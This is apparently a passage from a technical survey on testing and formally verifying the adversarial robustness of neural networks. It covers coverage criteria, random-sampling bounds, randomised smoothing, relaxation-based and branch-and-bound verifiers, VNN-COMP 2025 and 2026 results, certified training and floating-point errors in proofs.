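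*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applies a method from software testing that alternates between running a program on a concrete input and solving constraints. In the example network, both hidden units are inactive at the input (−0.2, 0.1). To activate h1 while leaving h2 inactive, a solver looks for a nearby input with x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, such as (−0.14, 0.16). The constraints are linear because the concrete run has fixed which units are active. Its tool, DeepConcolic, reached high coverage and found many adversarial examples.

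### Whether coverage tracks faults

Coverage is useful as a stopping rule only if test sets with higher coverage find more faults, or if networks become more robust as developers fix the faults those tests reveal. The early evidence for this was weak. Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to a test set and found that most of their coverage measures rose. But adding tests can never lower these measures, and other new inputs might have raised them just as much.

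In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li and colleagues argued that networks differ too much from hand-written programs for the comparison with code coverage to work. Measures like k-multisection coverage divide the units' possible outputs into many small cells. Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout this space, but natural images were very sparse in it. A covered cell can therefore contain adversarial examples, and many cells may contain no natural image. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reports that Li and colleagues also found no correlation between a test set's coverage and how many of its natural images the network misclassified.

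Dong and colleagues compared coverage with the robustness of the network itself in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). One of their robustness measures was the CLEVER score, an estimate of how far an input has to move before its class changes. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score, between −0.16 and −0.29.

In the largest of these experiments, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. They used PGD and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, and added a term that raises neuron coverage by rewarding more even activity across a layer's units. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the attack's success rate, one for each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. Only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. The two strongly positive ones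 came from the same network and attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the correlation for that network and attack was −0.67.

This design probably makes coverage look worse than it is, since the added term competes with the attack. The average success rate was 65% without the term and 35% at its greatest weight. The experiment is good evidence against maximising coverage when generating tests, but weaker evidence about test suites that have high coverage for other reasons. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn only against maximising neuron coverage when generating tests and don't call the measure useless.

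They also found that tests generated to raise coverage can be invalid or skewed toward one output. Many driving images from DeepXplore and a similar program, DeepTest, had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles as the expected answers. In another experiment, they started with equal numbers of images of all ten digits and raised coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the images as an 8, because images of an 8 activate more units than images of most other digits.

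In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues tested whether higher coverage also leads to better repairs. For each of eight networks, they added adversarial examples to the training data in ten steps of 250 images, choosing the images that raised coverage most, and retrained the network. Coverage rose, but robustness did not rise steadily with it. They compared twelve versions of coverage measures with eleven measures of robustness and attack quality, and every correlation was between −0.4 and 0.4. Networks retrained on coverage-guided examples resisted the kind of change that had produced those examples, such as blurring, but not PGD, while networks trained against PGD were vulnerable to changes such as blurring.

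A year later, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven coverage measures with the number of faults found by test sets of five sizes, across six combinations of network and dataset. It concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Coverage also has defenders. Yan et al. (2020), a different team from the Yan and colleagues cited elsewhere, found that structural and non-structural measures complement each other and identified practical uses for them. Researchers have also kept inventing new measures. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) groups those for feedforward networks by whether they concern single neurons, layers, paths through the network or connections between neurons.

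Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues presented in 2023, is one of the best-known newer measures. It uses no threshold. For each layer, it calculates the variances and covariances of the units' outputs and adds up their absolute values. NLC could therefore capture combinations of outputs, which the older measures miss.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that testers cannot use NLC to decide when to stop. Suppose two tests give a unit the outputs 10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger test set includes every test in the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the value, but then the order matters. The final value is 62.5 if the tests with outputs 5 and −5 come first and 100 if they come last. In experiments,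 the order changed NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so there is no equivalent of 100% coverage.

Kim and colleagues also object to judging coverage measures by adversarial examples. A test set of only adversarial examples finds many faults but may leave most ordinary behaviour untested, so a good coverage measure could reasonably give it a low value. This is a fair defence of coverage as a measure of how varied the tests are, but it doesn't help someone testing local robustness, because the faults they are looking for are adversarial examples.

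The newest results, for language models, fit this distinction. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song et al., 2026) tested coverage measures on five models built on the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The measures reflected the variety of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and the balance between classes in 30 of 33. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial examples, a gain the paper gives as 4.56% in its abstract and 3.35% in its introduction.

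Testers can treat low coverage as a sign of untested behaviour, but high coverage is a poor reason to stop looking for adversarial examples.

### A bound from random tests

Random sampling provides a stopping rule with a precise meaning. Suppose a fraction p of the perturbation set violates the property. The probability that n independent, uniformly random tests all pass is

(1 − p)^n

If the failure rate p is larger than about 3/n, the probability that n tests produce no failure is below 5%, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. So after n tests without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Claiming a rate below 1% takes 300 tests, and claiming a rate below one in a million takes three million. The number of tests required does not depend on how many inputs the network has.

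*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) calls such a result a statistical guarantee, a claim with a quantitative bound on its error. The guarantee depends on how the tester collects the sample. If a tester discards every batch that contains a failure and reports the first clean one, the 95% figure no longer applies.

At ε = 0.51, the square in the example has an area of 1.02² = 1.0404. The violations fill the strip where x1 > 0.5, which has an area of 0.0102, and two triangles next to it with a combined area of 0.0001. The failure rate is therefore 0.99%, and 300 random tests miss every violation about 5% of the time. A tester who saw 300 passes would correctly claim a failure rate below 1%, even though the network is not locally robust.

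The failure rate is also a poor measure of how hard it is for an attacker to find a violation. At ε = 0.5001, only about 0.01% of the square violates the property, so 300 random tests would all pass 97% of the time. Gradient search from a random start still finds a violation three times in four, the same as at ε = 0.51.

The difference grows with the number of inputs. The fast gradient sign method changes the score of a linear model by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the size of each weight. If each input instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical change in the score is only ε·m·√n. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the attacker's change is 28 times as large as the typical random change. If the margin is ten times the typical random change, the attacker can overcome it, but a random change does so with probability below e^−50,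 or about 2 in 10^22, so no feasible number of random tests would find the failure.

### Randomised smoothing

Random sampling can give a guarantee against an attacker if the sampling becomes part of the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard result in 2019, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. From a network f they build a new classifier g:

g(x) = the class that f most often gives to x + δ

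where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every input number. The attacker chooses x, but the noise comes afterwards. Moving x a short distance moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs by the same amount, and most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one, so the class probabilities can't change abruptly.

Suppose f gives class A to the noisy inputs with probability pA, and no other class has a probability above pB. Then g returns A for every input within a Euclidean distance of

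R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. If the only thing known about pB is that it is at most 1 − pA, the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). The worst case is a network whose boundary is a flat plane. The plane has to be at distance R from x for a share pA of the noise to fall on the near side, and class A keeps its majority until x itself crosses the plane.

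Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it. A small sample determines the most common class, and a second, independent sample gives a lower bound on pA that is wrong with probability at most α. Suppose σ = 0.5, α = 0.001, and all 100,000 samples give the same class. The lower bound is the value of pA at which this would happen with probability 0.001:

pA = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

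This gives Φ⁻¹(pA) ≈ 3.81 and a radius of about 1.9. A million samples, all classified the same way, would raise the radius only to 2.17. For a 784-pixel image, a Euclidean radius of 1.9 covers every perturbation that changes each pixel by at most 1.9/28, or about 0.068.

The guarantee applies only to g, not to f. At (0, 0) in the example network with σ = 0.5, f assigns class 0 to about 79% of the noisy inputs, so the guaranteed radius for g is about 0.40, while f keeps class 0 up to a Euclidean distance of 0.5. At (0.45, 0), f still gives class 0, but it assigns class 1 to about 52% of the noisy inputs, so g gives class 1. A smaller σ makes g more like f, but it also lowers the largest radius that a given number of samples can guarantee. With σ = 0.1 and 100,000 samples, that limit is 0.38.

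The method treats f as a black box, so it works for networks too large for most verifiers. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the ImageNet test photographs they tried. However, each certificate takes many thousands of runs of the network, and developers have to train f on noisy images for it to classify them well. The error probability applies to each image separately, so with α = 0.001, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. Predictions from g also rely on sampling, so they can differ from the certified class, though more samples make this less likely.

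### Probabilistic and conformal verification

Some methods directly measure how much of the perturbation set violates the property. For a small ReLU network, a program can calculate this fraction without sampling by dividing the set into regions where the network is linear and adding up the violating areas. The 0.99% for the example network was calculated this way, so it needs no confidence level. The number of regions can grow very quickly with the number of units, so larger networks usually require bounds or samples.

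In conformal verification, the tester draws n random inputs, calculates the margin of each and sorts the margins. The probability that one more random input has a margin below the k-th lowest is at most k/(n + 1). With n = 999 and k = 10, this bound is 1%. In the example at ε = 0.51, the tenth lowest margin is usually close to 0, because about 1% of the square has a negative margin.

The tester can use this bound without knowing anything about the network or the distribution of the inputs, as long as the new input comes from the same source as the sample. The bound is an average over all the samples the tester might have drawn, so it may not hold for a particular sample. The 3/n rule instead attaches a confidence level to a claim about one fixed network.

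Conformal bounds suit random disturbances, such as sensor noise or gusts of wind acting on a drone. An attacker's input doesn't come from the same distribution as the sample, so the bound doesn't apply to it. A tool that returns "unsatisfiable" for a VNN-LIB query because thousands of samples passed may also be wrong, since "unsatisfiable" means that no violating input exists.

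## Proving that no adversarial example exists

At ε = 0.4, every search for an adversarial example in the example network fails, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. A proof requires a lower bound on the margin that holds everywhere in the square. If this bound is 0 or more, the network outputs class 0 for every input in the square, so the property holds. Verifiers differ mainly in how they calculate the bound. Methods that get closer to the true minimum usually take more computation.

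### Three bounds for the example network

**Interval arithmetic** is the cheapest method. It works out the lowest and highest possible value of every unit, layer by layer. In the square, x1 and x2 each lie between −ε and ε, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −2ε and 2ε. The outputs h1 and h2 therefore each lie between 0 and 2ε, and their sum is at most 4ε. Therefore

margin = 1 − h1 − h2 ≥ 1 − 4ε

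At ε = 0.2 this bound is 0.2, which proves the property. At ε = 0.3 it is −0.2, which is inconclusive because the true minimum may be higher.

The bound is loose because the two intervals leave out how h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs. The unit h1 reaches 2ε only at (ε, ε), where h2 is 0, and h2 reaches 2ε only at (ε, −ε), where h1 is 0. *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues) gives an example in which a unit's value simplifies to x − y. Plain intervals put this value between −7 and 5, but keeping the formula in terms of x and y until the end narrows the range to between −3 and 1.

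**Linear relaxation** keeps such formulas. ReLU is not linear, so the method replaces it with a straight line that is never below it. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

The right-hand side is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u). Here l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so the line is z/2 + ε, which gives

h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + ε

h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + ε

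Adding these cancels x2, so h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2ε. Since x1 is at most ε, the sum is at most 3ε and the margin is at least 1 − 3ε. This proves the property at ε = 0.3, where the bound is 0.1, but not at ε = 0.4, where it is −0.2.

The example needs only lines above ReLU, because the margin falls as h1 and h2 rise. Deeper networks also need lines below it. Any line α·z with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, but some slopes give a better final bound than others. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent, much as an attack adjusts an input.

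**Splitting** removes the approximation. Once the sign of a ReLU's input is fixed, the unit's output is either 0 or the input itself, and both are linear. Three cases cover the square:

- If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0. Since h2 is at most 2ε, the margin is at least 1 − 2ε.
- If x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and h1 = x1 + x2, which is at most 2ε. The margin is again at least 1 − 2ε.
- If both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are at least 0, then h1 + h2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2ε. The margin is at least 1 − 2ε here too.

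The input (ε, 0) has a margin of exactly 1 − 2ε, so no better bound is possible. At ε = 0.4 the margin is at least 0.2 in all three cases, which proves the property.

| ε | Intervals, 1 − 4ε | Linear relaxation, 1 − 3ε | Splitting, 1 − 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.51 | −1.04 | −0.53 | −0.02 |

A proof method is sound if everything it proves is true. All three methods are sound, at least in exact arithmetic. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. Splitting on the signs is complete for ReLU networks. Intervals and linear relaxation are incomplete, as their negative bounds at ε = 0.4 show.

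A negative bound from the relaxation often comes with a false counterexample. At ε = 0.4 the relaxed network has its lowest margin, −0.2, at inputs such as (0.4, 0), where the lines allow h1 and h2 to be 0.6 each. In the real network both are 0.4, and the margin is 0.2. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes a general remedy from program verification, in which the verifier checks the counterexample against the real system and, if it is false, refines the approximation and tries again.

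### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU is unstable if its pre-activation is positive for some inputs in the perturbation set and negative for others. Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases to check, so k of them give up to 2^k cases. Thirty could require more than a billion cases, and image classifiers can have thousands of unstable ReLUs.

A cleverer method might avoid this growth for some networks, but probably not for all of them. Katz and colleagues proved in their 2017 Reluplex paper that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A yes answer can be checked quickly given the right hint, and a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem whose yes answers can be checked this way. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

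If we know which units of a ReLU network are active at some counterexample, we can find a counterexample in polynomial time by solving a set of linear inequalities.

The other half of the argument turns a known hard problem into a network. The problem 3-SAT asks whether a logical formula can be made true. The formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and every clause has to be true. The construction uses one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and a ReLU for each clause. For this clause the unit could be

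ReLU(c − a − b)

If a, b and c are all 0 or 1, the unit outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Two more units per variable rule out values between 0 and 1, because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. An input that makes every clause's unit and every x − ReLU(2x − 1) equal 0 exists exactly when the formula can be made true. A verifier that was always fast on such networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast.

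NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and competition results show that verifiers can handle many of these constructed networks. The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of 100 of them, encoding formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three verifiers solved all 100. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but completed only nine of the 50 proofs.

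The difficulty of verification also depends on how a network represents its function. Relusplitter, a program by Li and Nguyen, rewrites a network so that stable units become unstable while the function stays the same. The rewritten network satisfies a property exactly when the original does, but the property is harder to verify.

### Branch and bound

A branch-and-bound verifier first calculates a bound for the whole perturbation set. If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the set into parts and calculates a bound for each part. It continues until it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample in one. Splitting on every unstable unit would waste most of the work, because a quickly computed bound often settles a case early.

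In the example network at ε = 0.4, linear relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.2 over the whole square, so the verifier splits on the sign of x1 + x2. Where the sum is at most 0, the bound rises to 0.2 and no further split is necessary. In the other part, h1 is exactly x1 + x2, but the bound is still −0.2 because the relaxation of h2 is too loose near (0.4, 0.4). Splitting this part on the sign of x1 − x2 gives a bound of 0.2 on both sides. The proof therefore needs three cases instead of the four that two units could require.

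A verifier can also hand the splitting to a general-purpose solver. The usual encoding, which Zhu and colleagues take from the verifier MIPVerify, adds a variable a to each unstable unit h = ReLU(z):

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}

If a = 1, the constraints make h = z, and if a = 0, they make h = 0. The result is a mixed integer linear program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 gives exactly the upper line of the linear relaxation. Solvers start from this easier problem and then branch on the values of a. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses this kind of encoding for smaller networks.

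A third option is to split the perturbation set into smaller boxes, which works best when the network has few inputs. At ε = 0.4, splitting the square at x1 = 0 raises the relaxation's bound to 0.47 in the left half and −0.07 in the right half. Splitting the right half again at x2 = 0 gives a bound of 0 in both quarters, which is just enough to complete the proof.

The choice of split affects how much work remains. If the verifier splits at x2 = 0 instead, both halves have a bound of −0.07 and need further work. Lookahead branching tries several possible splits and compares the resulting bounds before it chooses one. In this example it would choose x1 = 0, because that settles half the square at once. Computing the trial bounds takes time but can avoid many later splits. With lookahead added, Marabou and α,β-CROWN were consistently faster and solved up to 57% more instances.

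At ε = 0.5, cutting the square into boxes would never finish. The true minimum of the margin is 0, and any box with its corner at (0.5, 0.5) contains inputs on both sides of the line x1 = x2, so h2 remains unstable however small the box is, and the relaxation gives a bound slightly below 0. Splitting on the signs still needs the same three cases.

### Reusing failed bounds

A bound that fails to prove a property can still narrow the search for a counterexample. At ε = 0.4, the relaxation shows that the margin is at least 0.2 − x1. This lower bound is negative only if x1 is above 0.2, so any counterexample must have x1 between 0.2 and 0.4. A verifier can discard the rest of the square.

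In the remaining strip, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −0.2 and 0.8 instead of −0.8 and 0.8. The line bounding ReLU from above becomes 0.8·z + 0.16, so h1 + h2 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.32 ≤ 0.96. The margin is therefore at least 0.04, which completes the proof without splitting on the sign of any ReLU input.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, added this idea to α,β-CROWN in two forms. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box of inputs, as in the example, using a formula that needs no solver. Complete clipping uses the constraint to tighten the bounds of selected units. This normally requires solving a linear program with as many variables as the network has inputs. Zhou and colleagues transform it into a problem with only one unknown number:

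L = max over β ≥ 0 of (a + βg)·x̂ − Σj |(a + βg)j|·εj + c + βh

Here a·x + c is the unit's linear lower bound, g·x + h ≤ 0 is the constraint, x̂ is the centre of the box, and εj is half its width in direction j. The number β determines how strongly the constraint affects the bound. Zhou and colleagues solve this problem about 880 times faster than the commercial solver Gurobi, with comparable accuracy.

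In tests, clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%. Verification sped up the most on control tasks. For a cart that balances a pole, verification took 1,602 seconds without clipping, 484 with relaxed clipping and 142 with complete clipping. For a two-dimensional model of a drone, α,β-CROWN ran out of time without clipping and finished in about 22 hours with complete clipping.

The developers made these measurements themselves. But on one of three competition benchmarks, complete clipping increased the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, because each subproblem took much longer even though there were fewer of them.

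### Attack first, then prove

A verifier wastes any time it spends trying to prove a false property, and branch and bound may have to examine millions of subproblems. Many verifiers therefore search for an adversarial example with an attack first. At ε = 0.51 in the example network, a few attack steps from a random start usually find one, so the verifier never has to calculate a bound.

NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, first tests a fixed number of inputs. If none violates the property, it tries a loose approximation, then tighter ones, and finally an exact analysis where possible. Agate runs its attack and its proof search at the same time. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen entered in the 2026 competition as a deliberately minimal baseline, runs PGD and then linear relaxation, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the question.

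An attack can also make the proof easier. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues built Agrify to find the smallest change that alters a network's answer. By default, MIPVerify searches within a distance of 1, which covers every possible image when pixels are scaled from 0 to 1. Agrify first runs PGD. If PGD finds an adversarial example at distance 0.1, the closest one can't be further away, so the exact solver only has to search within 0.1.

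The smaller range gives tighter bounds on the hidden units, so fewer units are unstable and need a variable a. In a small example by Zhu and colleagues, the bounds show that one of three hidden units is always active and another is always inactive, so the solver only has to branch on the third.

Agrify was up to 69 times faster than MIPVerify, Neurify and Venus, with the largest speedups on adversarially trained networks. By default, however, it searches only for adversarial examples that the network assigns to the class with the second-highest score. If it finds none, there could still be one that the network assigns to another wrong class, so proving full local robustness requires repeating the search for every wrong class.

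### Results of the 2025 competition

VNN-COMP compares these methods on the same problems. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025 the organisers ran every verifier on rented cloud machines of equal cost. The time limits for all instances in one benchmark could total at most six hours.

A verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong result, and earned nothing for a timeout. The organisers then scaled the points on each benchmark so that the best verifier received 100. With 16 benchmarks in the regular track, the maximum total was 1,600. Verifiers that finished within the time limit earned no extra points for speed.

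| Verifier | Score | Counterexamples found | Properties reported as proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,082 | 1,493 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,055 | 1,382 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,018 | 1,074 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 946 | 926 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 354 | 747 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 786 | 810 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 317 | 1,122 |

The top three verifiers differ more in how many proofs they complete than in how many counterexamples they find. PyRAT found 94% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but completed only 72% as many proofs. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from samples, so its "proofs" are unsound and its last figure is not comparable with the others. NNV also has a conformal method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

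The verifiers use different methods. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers to record each combination of active and inactive units that it finds to be impossible, and avoids that combination later. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, which express each value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, and so track which values depend on the same inputs. Kaulen and colleagues note that the best verifiers are converging on linear relaxation with branch and bound, running on graphics processors.

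α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances in total. This sounds like strong evidence that verification scales to large networks, but 1,080 of them come from safeNLP, whose networks classify sentences using 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 units. The individual benchmarks give a better picture:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Network inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
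| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| NN4Sys | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |

Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu. The original experiments took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. In 2025, three verifiers solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

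The table also shows that a network's number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every NN4Sys instance, including those on networks with tens of millions of parameters, but struggled with much smaller image classifiers when thousands of pixels could vary at once. The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of its 18 instances allow only one pixel to change, so solving them would not show that a verifier can handle changes to the whole image.

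The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images for which a basic linear relaxation already succeeds. The 129 solved instances therefore show how verifiers perform on difficult cases, not how often the networks are robust.

Transformers are even harder to verify, because their attention mechanism multiplies values that both depend on the input, and a ReLU relaxation doesn't cover such products. The competition's two vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, with two or three layers and three attention heads. Their designers also replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the perturbation set uses ε = 1/255. The benchmark excludes images for which PGD finds an adversarial example within 1,000 restarts, and images whose robustness is easy to prove.

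### Results of the 2026 competition

The organisers presented the next results in July 2026. The regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances and now included the vision transformers and VGG-16. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT.

The runner-up, vibecheck, was a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines known techniques, such as zonotopes, integer programming and adjustable slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers describe as "maybe new". Its second place shows that an AI system can now help build a competitive verifier quickly, but the code may still contain errors, which matter more in a verifier than in most programs.

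SuperSimple came ninth out of 13, although it never splits. It finished ahead of nnenum, which does split but entered only half of the regular benchmarks. Kaulen intended SuperSimple partly as a test of the benchmarks, since a benchmark that such a simple program can almost completely solve is no longer useful for measuring progress.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Some networks are robust but hard to verify because the bounds on their hidden units are loose. Certified training is meant to produce networks with tight bounds. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst input an attack finds, but that loss may be lower than the true maximum. Training with interval-bound propagation instead minimises an upper bound on the true maximum, calculated with interval arithmetic.

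For each training image, the program calculates the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible score of every other class. It then calculates the usual cross-entropy loss as if these were the network's scores. If training makes this loss small enough, the correct class has the highest score even in this worst case, and interval arithmetic alone proves local robustness for the image.

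In the example network at ε = 0.4, the worst-case scores are 1 for class 0 and 1.6 for class 1. Training could reduce the weights of h1 and h2 in the score y1 from 1 to 0.6. The highest possible y1 would then be 0.96, so intervals would prove the property with a margin of 0.04. But this change would also move the boundary between the classes. Along the line x2 = 0, class 1 would begin just above x1 = 0.83 instead of just above 0.5. If the correct class for (0.6, 0) is class 1, the new network would misclassify it.

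The smaller network with y1 = ReLU(2·x1) avoids the loose bound in another way. It has no terms that cancel each other, so interval arithmetic gives the exact result, 1 − 2ε. It gives the same answers as the original network inside the square at ε = 0.4, but not everywhere outside it. Certified training can therefore help by changing how a network computes its scores, but restricting the computation also limits which functions the network can learn.

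Later methods try to lose less accuracy. One approach adds a small share of the interval loss to ordinary adversarial training. One of the two vision transformers in the competition was trained this way, with a weight of 0.01 on the interval loss. Set-based training, which the CORA team developed, replaces intervals with zonotopes. CT-BaB uses branch and bound during training, and the α,β-CROWN team used it for a benchmark on controllers that must keep a drone stable.

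For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with recent methods and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier has proved local robustness:

| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
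| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. Cohen and colleagues' results on full-size ImageNet photographs apply only to smoothed classifiers.

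Timeouts leave some images undecided, so the true share of robust images may be higher than the certified accuracy. At ε = 2/255, the true share lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the ordinary CNN-7, and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide one. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

At ε = 8/255, even if every image on which the verifier timed out is robust, at most 36.83% of the test images are both correctly classified and robust for the ordinary CNN-7. The leading network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the same ε, and no known attack comes close to reducing it to 37%. At this ε, a developer currently has to choose between a network that is probably much more robust and one whose robustness is proven.

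Proofs also still take a lot of computing time for networks trained to make them easier. Of the 60,000 instances across the six networks, 2,994 reached the 1,000-second time limit without a result. Together, these used almost 35 days of computing time.

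## Errors in the proof: rounding, bugs and certificates

At ε = 0.5, the smallest margin of the example network is exactly 0, so the property holds if the query is y1 > y0 but fails if it is y1 >= y0. A verifier's own rounding can then change its result. If it calculates the smallest margin as 10⁻⁸, it will wrongly report the >= version as proven. If it calculates −10⁻⁸, it will fail to prove the > version, even though that version is true.

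The network also rounds when it runs. For the input (0.5, t), where t is 11·2⁻²⁸, or about 0.00000004, h1 + h2 is 1 in exact arithmetic, so the scores tie and the class is 0. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, h1 rounds up to 0.5 + 2⁻²⁴ and h2 rounds up to 0.5 − 2⁻²⁵, which add up to 1 + 2⁻²⁵. If the program does this addition in 32 bits too, the sum rounds to 1 and the class is still 0. If it does the addition in 64 bits, y1 stays just above 1 and the class is 1. A correct proof of the > version over the real numbers therefore doesn't hold for the program that switches to 64 bits.

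### Why the order of addition matters

A floating-point number has a fixed number of binary digits, so a computer has to round after almost every operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give two examples in *No Soundness in the Real World*. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. The result can also depend on the order of the terms. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1.

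A unit in a neural network may add hundreds of products, and because of rounding, the sum can depend on the order in which they are added. That order depends on the software library, the processor and the batch size (the number of inputs the program handles at once). When many processor cores share the work, the order can change from one run to the next. A verifier proves a property of one function of real numbers, but the deployed network may compute any of several slightly different functions. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that verifiers check the network's translation into ONNX, which can also differ from the original.

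These differences are often harmless. At ε = 0.4, the example network's smallest margin is 0.2. Calculating y1 takes three additions, and each adds an error of at most 6·10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic, so rounding can't change the class. Rounding becomes dangerous when the smallest margin is very close to 0, or when someone has designed the network to magnify rounding errors.

### False proofs about ordinary networks

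Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for adversarial examples that a verifier had "proven" not to exist. They used the verifier MIPVerify. They adversarially trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and these were provably robust on 94.63% of the test images at ε = 0.1 and 44.73% at ε = 2/255 respectively. Their search had three steps:

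1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove robustness around it. Changing the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ would make the proof fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find an image in the perturbation set whose margin is almost the lowest possible.
3. Make random changes of up to 2·10⁻⁷ per pixel to this image, keeping those that lower the margin in the program that actually runs the network.

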